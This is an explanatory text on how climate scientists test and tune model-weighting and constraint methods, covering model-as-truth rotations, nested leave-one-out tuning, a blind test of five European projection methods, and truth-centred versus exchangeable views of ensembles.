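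### The fitted quantity has to bear on the predicted one

Abramowitz and colleagues describe two properties that a selection can lack here. Temporal transitivity means that a method's fit to one period still holds in the period where it is applied. Metric transitivity means that the quantity used to fit the method also constrains the quantity it will predict. In Herger and colleagues' test, average temperature had temporal transitivity, because matching it in the past helped to predict it in the future, but it lacked metric transitivity for the change in temperature. Local trends lacked temporal transitivity, since past and future trends in the same model were only very weakly correlated.

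There is also a spatial version, for methods fitted in one region or at one scale and used at another. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that published studies have often just assumed metric transitivity. Their examples include an earlier paper by Abramowitz himself, which assumed that errors in maps of past temperature and rainfall were informative about global temperature at the end of the century. A model-as-truth test can check this assumption directly if the tester scores the quantity the user cares about.

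Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, describe a similar assumption behind ordinary model evaluation, that a model that gets some feature of the past climate wrong will also get it wrong in the future. They say most researchers accept this assumption, but warn that the role of particular circulation patterns may change this century. If so, even a quantity with an obvious physical connection to the target could stop being useful for evaluating models.

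Li and colleagues compared several fitted quantities for the same target, summer warming in China from 1995–2014 to 2041–2060 under high emissions. Their truths came from three models with many runs each: CanESM5 (very sensitive to greenhouse gases), EC-Earth3 (near the middle) and MIROC6 (at the low end). For each truth, they weighted the other 24 models by how well they matched the years 1971–2014, using the scheme of Knutti and colleagues. They scored the bias of the median, the width of the 5–95% range, and the overlap between the projected distribution and the distribution of the truth model's own runs, which is 1 when the two are identical.

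Weighting by the trend in China's average summer temperature worked best. With CanESM5 as the truth, the unweighted projection was 1.29 °C too cool, and weighting reduced this bias to about 0.8 °C and raised the overlap by 0.18. With MIROC6 as the truth, the projection moved down towards the true value and its range narrowed. Weighting by maps of average temperature did not reduce the bias for any of the three, and maps of local trends helped little or not at all. Combining the national trend with average temperature gave results in between.

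The results for EC-Earth3 show why a narrower range should not count as an improvement by itself, although Li and colleagues' width score treats it as one. The unweighted median was already about right for this model, so weighting mainly affected the range. Weighting by average temperature narrowed the range more than weighting by the national trend did, but the resulting range overlapped less with the truth.

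The size of the area used to calculate the trend also mattered. With CanESM5 as the truth, weights based on the global trend greatly improved the projection in western China, but did little for the east and made the projection worse in some places. Weights based on the national trend improved it fairly evenly across the country. Separate trends for east and west did slightly less well, and trends at single grid boxes barely helped. Li and colleagues suggest that global trends miss regional processes and that natural variability obscures local trends.

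They conclude that a useful quantity must meet two conditions. It must reflect the climate's response to greenhouse gases and other forcings clearly enough to stand out from natural variability, and that response must be related to the future change in question. Local trends fail the first condition, and average temperature fails the second. They used only three truth models, two of them at the extremes, where weighting can help most. But the conditions make physical sense and explain most of Herger and colleagues' results.

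Past trends can still be useful, despite Herger and colleagues' results. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* reports that the global trend over 1970–2014 correlates well with future warming across the CMIP6 models. Averaging over the globe or a large country removes much of the noise that obscures the trend in a single cell. The later start probably helps too, because greenhouse gases dominated the warming after about 1970, and Herger and colleagues began in 1956. Li and colleagues also averaged several runs of a model, where available, before calculating its trend, whereas Herger and colleagues used single runs.

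The evidence on combining measures is less clear. Li and colleagues found that adding average temperature to the trend only diluted it. Brunner and colleagues found that combining trends with maps of average climate and variability worked best overall for global warming. In their data, the trend had the strongest correlation with future warming, but it differed about as much between runs of one model as between models, so a model could match the observed trend by luck. The other measures give some protection against that. Whether adding them helps probably depends on how noisy the trend is for the region and season.

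Precipitation is harder to constrain, and none of the five methods that O'Reilly and colleagues tested substantially improved projections of European rainfall. In winter many of them made the projections worse, especially in northern Europe, where even the combination of all five did worse than no constraint. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest two likely reasons: the past change in European rainfall is small compared with its natural variability, and future changes depend heavily on shifts in atmospheric circulation, which none of the methods directly constrains.

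## Setting a method's parameters with the same test

Researchers also use the model-as-truth test to tune a method. The weight formula has two constants that they must choose, σ_D for performance and σ_S for similarity. A good fit to the past does not show how strongly past errors should affect the weights. A tester can try several values of a constant, running the test for each value with each model in turn as the truth, and keep the value that scores best.

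Which value wins depends on the score. The table shows this for the four-model example. As σ_D shrinks, the nearest model takes all the weight, and as it grows, equal weights return. (Equal weights have a spread/error ratio of 0.71 here, not the 0.87 given earlier, because these standard deviations have no small-sample correction.)

| σ_D (°C) | Weight on model B when A is the truth | Standard deviation of that projection (°C) | RMSE over all four rotations (°C) | Spread/error ratio |
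|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

A tester who looked only at the RMSE would choose the smallest σ_D. With A as the truth, that choice gives a projection of 2.6 °C with no range around it, but the true value is 2.0 °C.

### How strong to make the weights

Knutti and colleagues faced this choice when they projected Arctic sea ice in September under moderate emissions. Judged by the correlation between predicted and true ice extent, a small σ_D was best. It would also have matched the observed loss of ice more closely. They rejected it because correlation ignores the stated range. Instead they counted how often the truth fell inside the 5–95% range, and found that σ_D had to be at least 0.37 for this to happen in 90% of cases. (The value has no unit because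 they had rescaled the distances.)

With σ_D set to 0.37, September ice is almost gone by 2100 in the weighted projection, and the 5–95% range is zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to support any conclusion. The central Arctic also warms by up to 2 °C more in the weighted projection than in the unweighted one. When Knutti and colleagues weighted by each of their four measures separately, the ice declined either faster than in the unweighted projection or at much the same rate.

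The value of 0.37 came from an ensemble that included near-copies and repeated runs, which can make a method look too good. With one model per institution, the same rule gave 0.57 and ranges about 20% wider. Knutti and colleagues kept the smaller value, arguing that the larger one might be too cautious because it accommodates models with extreme behaviour. The larger value seems easier to defend, since the real Earth has no near-copy in the ensemble. But they raise a fair question about whether a model that anyone would dismiss as unrealistic should influence the tuning.

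Sanderson and colleagues were more cautious. They needed one set of weights for all the projections in the fourth US National Climate Assessment, and based it on twelve measures of climate over the contiguous United States and Canada. Their "skill radius" serves the same purpose as σ_D, and they express it as a fraction of the distance between the observations and the best model.

Three criteria gave three different values for the radius. The weighted average fitted the observations best at a radius of about 0.4. It predicted the withheld futures best at about 0.7, where its error was 9–10% smaller than that of the plain average. At radii below 0.8, the truth fell outside the 10–90% range too often. The researchers chose 0.8 because they considered any risk of overly narrow ranges unacceptable in such a widely read report.

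The choice affects the projected global warming between 1980–2000 and 2080–2100 under high emissions:

| Skill radius | Share of models holding 90% of the weight | Projected warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% (two models) | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 3.45 |
| 0.8 (chosen) | 80% | 3.7 |
| No skill weighting | – | 3.9 |

Tuning on past fit alone would have lowered the projection by a further 0.25 °C, more than the 0.2 °C effect of the adopted weighting. Stronger weighting does not always shift the projection in the same direction. At a setting of 0.1, the projection depends on two models that happen to warm a lot, and weighting that strong also made predictions of the withheld futures less accurate.

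### Setting σ_S without the futures

The similarity constant is easier to set, because scientists already know that some models are closely related. Sanderson and colleagues looked for a value that would give nearly full weight to models without known relatives and about 1/n to each of n variants of the same model. With the value they chose, the unrelated HadCM3 keeps 98% of its weight and the three MPI variants keep 35–38% each. However, four variants of the GISS model also keep 37–38% each, above the 25% target.

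One reviewer asked why they did not assign the GISS models a weight of one quarter each. *Response to Reviewer 1*, the published exchange with the paper's reviewers, explains that some family ties cross institutions, such as those between NorESM and CESM, and would be missed by a researcher who didn't know about them. Knutti and colleagues used a σ_S of 0.5 and found that it mattered much less than σ_D. Brunner and colleagues arrived at 0.54 from repeated runs of the same models. Sanderson's and Brunner's approaches to setting σ_S do not need a simulated future, so using either one does not compromise a later test.

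### Choosing the measures and the size of model error

Brunner and colleagues set σ_D by a fixed rule based on the coverage check, choosing the smallest value for which 80% of the truths fell inside the 10–90% range. Across two emission scenarios and two future periods, the rule gave values from 0.35 to 0.58, although the historical data were the same each time. They used the average, 0.43.

They compared five mixtures of measures, in which the temperature trend got anywhere from none to all of the weight and the other measures shared the rest. Every mixture improved the median skill, by up to 25% for mid-century. They also looked at the 5th and 25th percentiles of skill to see how much harm each mixture did when it failed. An even split gave the best combination of typical gain and limited harm.

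With these settings and real observations, the method gives the 3.7 °C of warming reported earlier. The 66% range is 3.1–4.6 °C, 13% narrower than without weights. It narrows mainly at the top because several of the hottest models received very little weight. CanESM5, for example, received less than a twentieth of the weight it would have had under equal weighting. Under low emissions, the average falls by 0.1 °C, to 1.0 °C, and the 66% range narrows by 24%.

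In *Accounting for skill in trend, variability, and autocorrelation facilitates better multi-model projections*, Olson, An and colleagues (2019) tuned the assumed size of the models' errors. They estimated it from the gap between each model and its nearest neighbour, then multiplied that estimate by an error factor, f. A larger f gives wider ranges, so they adjusted f by trial and error until the 90% ranges contained the truth in about 90% of the rotations. They avoided estimating f from present-day observations because modellers have developed their models to match those observations, which could make f too small.

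The tuned values ran from 0.75 to 3.75 across experiments with 13 to 29 models. Some of that variation reflects different quantities, such as Korean summer temperatures and the Atlantic overturning circulation. But for Korean summers alone, starting the historical period in 1950 instead of 1973 raised f from 0.75 to 2.3 in the new method. The small ensembles also make the tuning imprecise, since with 13 models one more miss lowers coverage by 8 percentage points.

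Olson and colleagues used the same rotations to compare two methods, one that weights models by trend and a new one that also accounts for year-to-year variability. With the longer Korean record, the new method reduced the average width of the 90% range from 4.28 to 3.60 °C and the average error from 0.96 to 0.79 °C. The comparison is reasonably fair because they had tuned both methods for coverage. When they applied the methods to real observations, using f from the longer-record tests, the new one raised projected Korean warming by the end of the century from 4.9 to 5.6 °C.

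Olson and colleagues could check a tuned f against reality only once. They weighted models on a temperature index of the Atlantic circulation for 1880–1945 and predicted the index's change by 1965–2004, using the f from the corresponding model-as-truth test. The two methods had almost equal errors, 0.42 and 0.41 °C, but a single outcome cannot show whether f was right. The researchers warn that the correct f may be higher than the tuned one if the models share errors, and they recommend publishing an equal-weight projection alongside the weighted one.

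### Why a tuned method still needs a test

If a tester adjusts a method until its 90% ranges contain 90% of the truths, that coverage is no evidence that the method is reliable, because the tester used every model's future to get it. Skill scores have the same problem when someone tries several settings and reports the best score, since part of the best setting's lead may be luck.

Craig Bishop, who reviewed Sanderson and colleagues' paper, called the tuning an "in-sample" test and warned of overfitting. He also pointed out that tuning the radius on historical data alone would have set it at about 0.4, and the weighted average would then have predicted the future no better than a plain average. Sanderson and colleagues replied that they tuned only one parameter and used the futures only to make the weights weaker than those from the historical fit.

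The reply is fairly convincing about the choice of 0.8, because tuning one constant leaves little room for overfitting and 0.8 was not the value with the best skill score. But the coverage at 0.8 is still not independent evidence. The risk of overfitting also grows with the number of choices. Brunner and colleagues selected both σ_D and a mixture of measures, and someone who also tried different regions, periods and variables could easily find a combination that did well by chance.

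Near-copies make the problem worse because they affect the tuning as well as the final score. When Sanderson and colleagues left models closely related to the one treated as truth in the ensemble, the best apparent reduction in error rose to about 15% for temperature and 30% for precipitation.

### Nested leave-one-out

The remedy is to put the tuning inside a second loop:

1. Set aside one model as the outer truth, and remove its close relatives.
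2. Run the complete leave-one-out test on the remaining models with every candidate setting, and choose a setting by the usual rule.
3. Use that setting to weight the remaining models against the outer truth's past, and predict its future.
4. Score the prediction, restore the full ensemble, and repeat with the next outer truth.

The scientist chooses the setting without using the outer truth's future, so the outer scores measure the whole procedure, including the tuning. For the real projection, the scientist repeats the tuning on the full ensemble.

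Suppose there are 100 candidate settings, from 20 values of σ_D and five mixtures of measures. With 30 models, ordinary tuning takes 3,000 weightings and nested tuning takes 30 × 29 × 100, or 87,000. With 20 models, nested tuning takes 38,000. This takes little computation with the weight formula, because the distances between models need calculating only once. It would take more with a method like that of Olson and colleagues, who drew at least 100,000 random samples for most of their trend weights.

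The shortage of models is a more serious limit, because the outer loop gives only one result per model. Even if an 80% range had exactly 80% coverage and the truths were independent, the measured coverage would typically be off by about 9 percentage points with 20 models and 7 with 30. A nested test of this size can expose a badly overconfident method, but it can't reliably distinguish 80% coverage from 75%. Removing related models reduces the numbers further. The inner loop can still show that the tuning depends too much on individual models, if the chosen σ_D changes a lot from one outer truth to the next.

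Brunner and colleagues' second test, on 27 older models, served as an outer loop because they had fixed all the settings beforehand. The gain in that test was somewhat smaller, but it is better evidence for their method than the gain in the test they used for tuning.

### When wrong weights do more harm than equal ones

Careful tuning cannot help much if past performance contains little information about the future. Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* summarises a 2010 study in which he and his colleagues combined two artificial models using optimal, random and worst-possible weights, and compared the errors with those from equal weights. In many cases, inappropriate weights increased the error by more than optimal weights could reduce it.

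Suppose two models have independent errors, and the second has twice the mean squared error of the first. The best weights are two thirds for the first and one third for the second. Compared with equal weights, they reduce the mean squared error by 11%, while swapping them by mistake increases it by 33%.

Seasonal forecasting provides a real example because forecasters can check many past forecasts. Weigel describes a combination of two forecasting systems in which weights based on 40 years of data beat equal weights, but weights based on fewer than 20 years did worse. Climate scientists have no comparable record of checked end-of-century projections. Weigel concludes that equal weights may be safer for many applications, unless what scientists observe is clearly related to what they want to predict.

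Reto Knutti co-authored the 2010 paper, but he and his colleagues defended weighting in 2017. They argue that weights unrelated to the projected quantity are a serious danger mainly when there are few models or when a few models hold most of the weight. In a large ensemble, such weights are effectively random and should not change the result much. Knutti and his colleagues consider equal weights just as risky when scientists know that poor models or repeated copies are distorting the average.

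The coverage rule partly protects against Weigel's problem. If the measures are irrelevant, strong weights produce narrow ranges in the wrong places and many truths fall outside them, so the rule raises σ_D until the weights are nearly equal. Moderate weighting is therefore reasonable when there is also a physical reason to expect the past measure to matter, as there is for Arctic sea ice. Otherwise, equal weights with the near-copies removed are probably the better default.

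## Choosing what stands in for reality

The choice of stand-in truth can change how well a method appears to perform. Brunner and colleagues found a smaller median gain when older models served as the truth, and Sanderson and colleagues found a larger one when close relatives of the truth stayed in the ensemble. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest choosing a stand-in that resembles the remaining models about as closely as real observations do, both in the quantities the method fits and in the ones it predicts.

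If the stand-in is much closer to the other models than reality is, the method's task is easier than it will be with real data. If the stand-in is much farther away, the method may fail for reasons that would not arise in practice. Abramowitz and colleagues stress that the aim is to check whether a method suits its intended use, and that making the test as hard as possible does not serve that aim.

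### Measuring the resemblance

The distances already computed for the weight formula are enough for a first check. The tester can compare the smallest D_i, which is the distance from the observations to their nearest model, with each stand-in's smallest S_ij, which is the distance from that stand-in to its nearest remaining model.

In the four-model example, models A to D warmed by 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 °C over the historical period. If the real Earth warmed by 0.9 °C, the nearest models, B and C, are each off by 0.1 °C. When any of the four models is treated as the truth, the nearest remaining model is off by 0.2 °C, so the test is somewhat harder than the real task.

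Real cases are less clear, partly because observational data sets disagree. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that a tester can treat each observational data set as one more model and measure how far it lies from the others. If two data sets are almost as far apart as two models, nobody can say precisely how similar a stand-in should be.

Two models can produce similar temperatures through different mechanisms, so a tester who compares only temperature may take them for near-copies. Comparing more variables makes this mistake less likely.

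A more serious limit is that the tester can only compare past climates. The rule also requires resemblance in the predicted quantity, but nobody can measure how far the real climate of 2050 lies from the models. The rule is therefore good at excluding stand-ins that are too close to the other models, but it cannot guarantee that the rest are far enough away, especially if all the models share an error.

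### Deciding which models are relatives

One way to find related models is to compare their outputs. Tracing their code would be more direct, but Abramowitz and colleagues found almost no studies that had tried, because modelling groups rarely document a model's full history and often do not publish its code. Boé's 2018 study of shared components instead treated two components as the same if they had the same major version number, so versions 4 and 4.5 of a land model counted as one. However, groups do not number their versions consistently, and a small change in the number can accompany a large change in the code.

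Climate models with common ancestry mostly produce similar output. In 2011 and 2013, Knutti and co-workers grouped models by their simulated temperature and precipitation, and models with shared components tended to end up close together.

The simplest way to identify related models is by institute or model name. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that keeping one model per institute may stop working as institutes increasingly copy or jointly develop models. A rule based on distance may instead remove an independent model that resembles the model treated as truth only because both are accurate. It seems safest to remove the known relatives first and then use distances to look for any that remain.

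### From easy stand-ins to hard ones

The easiest stand-in is a **sister run**, a run of a model that has other runs in the ensemble. The right answer is then practically in the ensemble already, so passing this test shows very little, though a method that fails it is broken.

Sister runs are more useful for measuring noise. *GCMagicc v1* (Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2026) compared end-of-century warming in 799 pairs of runs, each pair from the same model under the same scenario. The difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of 0.24 °C. If the runs vary independently, each one strays from its model's typical response by about 0.17 °C. Even a method that predicted that response perfectly would usually miss a single run by roughly that much.

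In the ClimateBench v2.0 protocol, Watson-Parris and colleagues similarly use a model's own output to decide whether the gap between the model and real observations is larger than chance would produce. They take segments from the model's control run, a long simulation with no change in forcing, and treat them as observations. The resulting gaps show how large a mismatch can get when the model is correct by definition.

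The tester can use a different model as the truth. In ordinary leave-one-model-out testing, the tester removes every run of the truth model from the ensemble, so the method needs a link between past and future that holds across models. Related models with different names stay in the ensemble, so some of the apparent skill may come from shared code.

Using only one model from each institute removes most of the closely related models but makes the ensemble smaller. Testers can compare the result with that from the full ensemble, as Knutti and colleagues did for Arctic sea ice, to see how much the related models improved the full-ensemble result.

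Some model families span several institutes. If the tester removes all of a family's members together and uses one of them as the truth, the test shows whether the method still works without any other models from that group of developers. The result depends on how accurately the tester has listed the family's members.

**A newer generation.** The imperfect-model test usually treats a newer model as reality and applies the method to an ensemble of older ones. CMIP6 models, for example, treat supercooled cloud droplets and the effects of aerosols on clouds more fully than CMIP5 models do, and modelling groups ran them with slightly different forcings. Testers can therefore check how a method performs when reality contains something the ensemble lacks, and whether the ensemble's spread was wide enough.

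O'Reilly and colleagues defend the difference in forcings, arguing that it resembles what happens when scientists apply a method to the real world. For example, Watson-Parris and colleagues say that the simulations they currently compare with observations after 2015 in ClimateBench v2.0 leave out the 2020 cut in the sulphur content of ship fuel and the water vapour that the Hunga Tonga eruption put into the stratosphere in 2022.

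Many newer models are direct successors of older ones, so the two generations are not entirely independent. When Brunner and colleagues tested CMIP6 weights on CMIP5 truths, they excluded models in a direct line of development. O'Reilly and colleagues kept such models, for simplicity and to treat all their methods alike. They cite experiments with one method in which keeping them raised the median gain by a few percentage points but made failures more likely. They consider the overall effect small.

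### GCMagicc and its thirteen families

GCMagicc is a machine-learning emulator, a program that imitates climate models with a tiny fraction of the computation. Meinshausen and colleagues trained it on 32 CMIP6 models and on ERA5, which reconstructs the weather since 1940 from observations and a weather model. They hoped a version trained on ERA5 alone might project future warming without inheriting the climate models' biases.

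That version gave a rather narrow range of future warming, which a reader could mistake for a real reduction in uncertainty. To check the range, Meinshausen and colleagues treated each CMIP6 model in turn as the truth. They trained a fresh copy of the emulator only on that model's historical run, ran it forward, and compared its end-of-century warming with the model's own. The errors were considerable, and adding them to the ERA5-based projection made the range about as wide as the IPCC's.

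They also ran a leave-one-family-out test with a simplified emulator that divides the globe into only 12 cells. They sorted the 32 models into 13 families and left out one family's future runs at a time. They trained the emulator on that family's historical runs and on all the data from the other families, including their future runs. The emulator then predicted the left-out family's warming by 2081–2100.

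The first four characters of a model's name determined its family. EC-Earth and GISS have five members each, while FGOALS-g3, SAM0-UNICON and UKESM1 are each the only member of their family. This rule is simple and reproducible, but it separates UKESM1 from HadGEM3, although UKESM1 is built around HadGEM3's physical core. When UKESM1 serves as the truth, the emulator can therefore still learn from a close relative's simulations of the future.

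Meinshausen and colleagues point out a different limitation. They kept ERA5 in the training data every time, so the emulator always learned from the real historical record, whichever family they left out. They therefore say that the test measures how well the emulator generalises to an unseen model family, but not how well it would predict an unseen real world.

Finally, they added the errors from this test to warming estimates from an emulator trained on ERA5 alone. The resulting 5–95% ranges were about 2.3 °C wide in every scenario. The IPCC's ranges are narrower in every scenario it assessed except the one with the highest emissions, where the IPCC's range is 2.40 °C wide and the emulator's is 2.32 °C. Meinshausen and colleagues conclude that this emulator does not reduce uncertainty about future warming. For their published projections, they tied GCMagicc to a simple climate model that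 reproduces the IPCC's ranges.

The conclusion is sound, but the 2.3 °C width deserves little weight. The study pooled the errors from all scenarios, which makes the width almost constant. Under the lowest emissions, the range starts at 0.71 °C above the 1850–1900 level, which is less than the warming that has already happened. The study also counted the emulator's random variation twice, which widens the ranges. The errors came from emulators trained on other models' simulations of the future, while the estimates came from one trained only on ERA5. The test therefore doesn't support a narrower range, but it doesn't rule out getting one with a better emulator.

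### Keeping the answers out of machine-learned models

The perfect-model experiments that ClimateBench v2.0 sets for machine-learned climate models closely resemble the first GCMagicc test. Watson-Parris and colleagues exempt physical models from these experiments because a physical model's response to greenhouse gases emerges from its equations rather than from training.

The machine-learned model has to succeed with each of several physical models standing in for reality. If it had merely acquired a tendency to predict 2 °C of warming, it would look excellent when tested against a physical model that warmed by 2 °C, and the problem would show only with one that warmed by a different amount, such as 1.5 or 3 °C. Watson-Parris and colleagues think that success with several different models would make such a system "a compelling tool", but they doubt that any test could be sufficient grounds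 for trusting a projection.

Leakage is a particular danger with machine learning. It is direct when the training data contain the future the system has to predict. Indirect leakage is harder to notice, and can happen when the data contain the future of a near-copy of the model treated as truth, or when developers choose a design because it did well on the test cases. The rule that a system must work from historical data alone would, if applied strictly, exclude futures simulated by related models as well as the future of the model treated as truth. But the rule cannot stop developers from trying many designs and submitting the one that works best on models whose futures are already public.

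The protocol applies similar precautions to real observations. The organisers reserve the years after 2015 for testing, and they score maps using spatial patterns derived from earlier data and fixed in advance. If a score covers years on which a system may have trained, the scorecard labels it "in-sample".

Watson-Parris and colleagues want the same separation for any model with adjustable parameters, including physical ones. This will be hard to ensure for physical models newer than CMIP6, because their developers have already seen how much the Earth warmed after 2015.

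### A blind test of five methods

O'Reilly and colleagues used runs from a newer generation of models as stand-ins and blinded the test. They put 125 CMIP6 runs under very high emissions on a common grid, removed most of the identifying information, numbered the runs at random and published only the years 1860–2014. Five research groups then treated each history as if it were the observed record and used it to constrain CMIP5-era projections.

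Each group predicted how temperature and precipitation would change between 1995–2014 and 2041–2060, in summer and in winter, for northern Europe, central Europe and the Mediterranean. This made 12 projections for each history and method, or 7,500 in all, minus a few that one group withheld because its fit was physically implausible. The organisers revealed the futures only after all the groups had submitted.

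| Method | How it uses the history | Can the constrained range extend beyond the original one? |
|---|---|---|
| A (REA) | Gives more weight to models with small past biases and with projections close to the average | No |
| B (CALL) | Rescales many runs of a single model to fit the region's past changes | Yes |
| C (ClimWIP) | Weights models by past fit and distinctness, in the manner of Knutti and colleagues | No |
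| D (KCC) | Starts from the spread of the models' responses and updates it with past warming | No |
| E (ASK) | Rescales the models' average response to match the size of past changes | Yes |

Blinding helps because, even with nested tuning, a researcher who knows the results can still change the variables, the period or the method itself. Here, the groups had to commit to their choices before anyone scored them.

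The blinding depended on good faith. The CMIP6 archive is public, so a group could probably have matched a numbered history to its source run and looked up the rest. O'Reilly also helped both to prepare the anonymised data and to apply the methods. Nothing in the results suggests that anyone took advantage of this, and method B, which O'Reilly had helped to develop, had the worst single failure for summer temperature. A stricter design would use different people to organise the test and to apply the methods.

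### What the blind test found

This table compares each method's constrained projection with its projection before the constraint. "Combined" means an equal mixture of all five methods, with 5,000 possible outcomes drawn from each.

| | Separate methods | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Summer temperature | Most improved. A and C did not reduce the error in central Europe, and B did harm in the Mediterranean | Improved, with the best average rank over the three regions |
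| Winter temperature | Most improved in the Mediterranean, with smaller gains elsewhere. A did harm in all three regions and E in northern Europe | Improved everywhere, though less than in summer, and again had the best average rank |
| Summer precipitation | Little change, except that E did harm in central Europe and the Mediterranean | No real improvement |
| Winter precipitation | No real improvement, and many did harm, particularly in northern Europe | Did harm in northern Europe |

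The summer temperature results are among the best evidence that constraint methods can work, because the groups obtained them blind and on models from another generation. When a method didn't improve the projections, it usually didn't make them much worse. The constrained projections also tended to be higher when the model standing in for reality had more global warming, even for methods that used no global data. So a region's past seems to contain usable information about how strongly the whole planet is responding.

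In winter, temperatures vary more from year to year, which makes the past response harder to detect. This is probably why the gains were smaller.

The failure on precipitation is surprising because Europe's observations contain a drying trend that might have been expected to help the methods. O'Reilly and colleagues recommend further work on why the methods could not use this kind of signal. Until this is understood, they advise caution with constrained regional precipitation projections outside the tropics, which may be less accurate than unconstrained ones.

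Combining the methods worked well for two reasons. The correlations between their temperature projections were mostly below 0.7, so the methods contributed partly different information and some of their errors cancelled out. Most of the methods also gave ranges that were too narrow, and the mixture was wider than most of them. This second benefit is somewhat accidental, because disagreement between the methods happened to make up for the uncertainty that each had left out. Disagreement can also make the mixture too wide, as it did in the Mediterranean summer.

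The mixture was especially useful for unlikely outcomes. When the methods were used separately, too many truths warmed by more than the 99th percentile of the projection. In summer, B and E did most to correct this in the mixture, because they rescale the response and so can reach temperatures that no model in the original ensemble simulated. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest combining several methods where possible in regions not tested this way. That is sensible for temperature, but the precipitation results give no reason to expect the same benefit for precipitation.

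These scores are probably more uncertain than the published intervals imply. O'Reilly and colleagues estimated the intervals by resampling the 125 cases as though they were independent, but many cases are runs of the same model. A method that handles one run of a model well will probably handle that model's other runs well too.

### Why leave-one-out would have missed the overconfidence

An ordinary leave-one-out test could hardly have shown how overconfident the summer temperature projections were, because it draws both the truth and the ensemble from the same set of models. A model far from the others produces a large error when it serves as the truth, but it also widens the ensemble when any other model takes that role, so errors and spread grow together.

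In the four-model example, the equal-weight spread/error ratio would still be 0.87 if the four futures were ten times closer together, even though the ensemble might then be far too narrow compared with reality.

Now suppose that three newer models serve as the truth and warm by 3.4, 4.2 and 4.6 °C. The four older models project 2.85 °C with a standard deviation of 0.75 °C. Their errors are 0.55, 1.35 and 1.75 °C, which gives a root-mean-square error of 1.31 °C and a ratio of spread to error of 0.57. This test reveals the overconfidence because the newer models do not contribute to the spread.

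### Were the stand-ins too sensitive?

Many CMIP6 models have a higher climate sensitivity than any CMIP5 model, so the test may have been unfair. O'Reilly and colleagues split the 125 stand-ins into 38 with sensitivities within the CMIP5 range and 87 with sensitivities above it, then scored the two groups separately.

Projections were more accurate for the 38, as expected for models that resemble the older ensemble. The constraints improved temperature projections in both groups, so the overall benefit did not come only from the extreme cases. But the relative gains were much larger for the 87, because a very sensitive model leaves a strong signal in its history, and a method that detects it has a large initial error to correct. The overconfidence also came mainly from the 87. Including so many sensitive stand-ins therefore made both the methods' relative gains and their overconfidence look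 larger.

There is a good argument that the methods could still have passed the test. Sensitivity describes eventual warming, so a model can have very high sensitivity without warming exceptionally by mid-century. A large majority of the 125 stand-ins had changes for 2041–2060 within the range of the CMIP5 models, so even a weighting method, which cannot leave that range, could in principle have got these cases right. O’Reilly and colleagues conclude that the histories of the more sensitive models had features that the older models did not capture well or that the methods did not use.

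By the similarity rule of Abramowitz and colleagues, however, many of the stand-in histories were too far from the ensemble. When O'Reilly and colleagues applied the five methods to real observations, the projections for summer temperature changed only modestly, whereas many of the stand-in histories had changed them a lot. They infer that the real record fits the older ensembles better than many of the CMIP6 histories do. With real observations, the combined method gave a median summer warming between 1995–2014 and 2041–2060 of just under 2 °C for northern Europe, with a 5–95% range from below 1 to about 3 °C, and a little over 2 °C for central Europe and the Mediterranean.

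So the test probably overstated how often these ranges would miss the real outcome. It was still a reasonable stress test, because a high sensitivity remains possible. Meinshausen and colleagues cite recent studies suggesting that warming may exceed the IPCC's assessment, in which case the hottest models would look less extreme.

The mixture of stand-ins also affects a method's measured coverage. The 87 make up 70% of the runs, but a model with many runs counts many times, so 70% is neither the share of CMIP6 models with such a high sensitivity nor the probability that the Earth has one. Suppose that a method's 90% range contained the truth for 90% of the less sensitive stand-ins and 60% of the more sensitive ones. With 38 less sensitive and 87 more sensitive stand-ins, its overall coverage would be 69%. If only a fifth of the stand-ins were highly sensitive, its coverage would be 84%.

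Testers should therefore publish the scores for each group and count each model once, however many runs it has. For European summers, the 38 less sensitive stand-ins are probably the better guide to the gain a planner can expect. The other 87 give an idea of how badly the ranges could fail if the Earth is more sensitive than the older models are.

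## What a passed test shows about the real climate

Every stand-in described so far, from a sister run to a model of a newer generation, is itself a climate model. Anyone who trusts a method with real measurements because it passed such a test is reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The method beat equal weights when models took turns as the truth.
2. The Earth relates to the models as the models relate to one another.
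3. So the method will probably beat equal weights for the Earth.

The rotations provide evidence that the method works when one of the models is treated as the truth. Extending that result to the real climate requires assuming that the Earth relates to the models as they relate to one another. The rotations don't test this assumption, and researchers often leave it unstated.

### Two pictures of where the truth lies

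Statisticians describe how an ensemble relates to reality in two main ways. In the truth-centred picture, also called "truth plus error", each model equals the truth plus its own error, so the models scatter around the truth. In the exchangeable picture, the truth is another draw from the distribution that produced the models, so it can lie anywhere a model could.

The two pictures give very different chances that the truth lies outside the range of an ensemble of 21 independent models. If the models scatter evenly around the truth, each is equally likely to fall above or below it, and the chance that all 21 fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)²¹, or about one in a million. If the truth is just another draw, it is equally likely to take any of 22 places in the ranking. Two of those places lie outside the models' range, so the chance is 2/22, or about 9%.

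The two pictures also imply different errors for the plain average. Let s be the standard deviation across the models. In the truth-centred picture, the average of N models typically misses the truth by s/√N, which is 0.22s for 21 models and shrinks towards zero as N grows. In the exchangeable picture, it typically misses by s√(1 + 1/N), which is 1.02s for 21 models and never falls below s.

In the blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, about their paper on the third CMIP round (CMIP3), Annan and Hargreaves (2010) argue that the truth-centred picture, in which models scatter evenly around the truth, is implausible. Nobody knows the truth, so nobody could arrange models that way. The picture also implies that scientists could get nearly perfect predictions by building enough models and averaging them, without learning anything new about the climate. For the climate sensitivities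 of the CMIP3 models, it gives a 90% range of 2.7–3.4 °C, which they consider absurdly narrow. Treating the truth as another draw from the same distribution as the models gives 2.1–4.4 °C. They consider that range reasonable but attribute this partly to luck, because its ends depend on a few outlying models.

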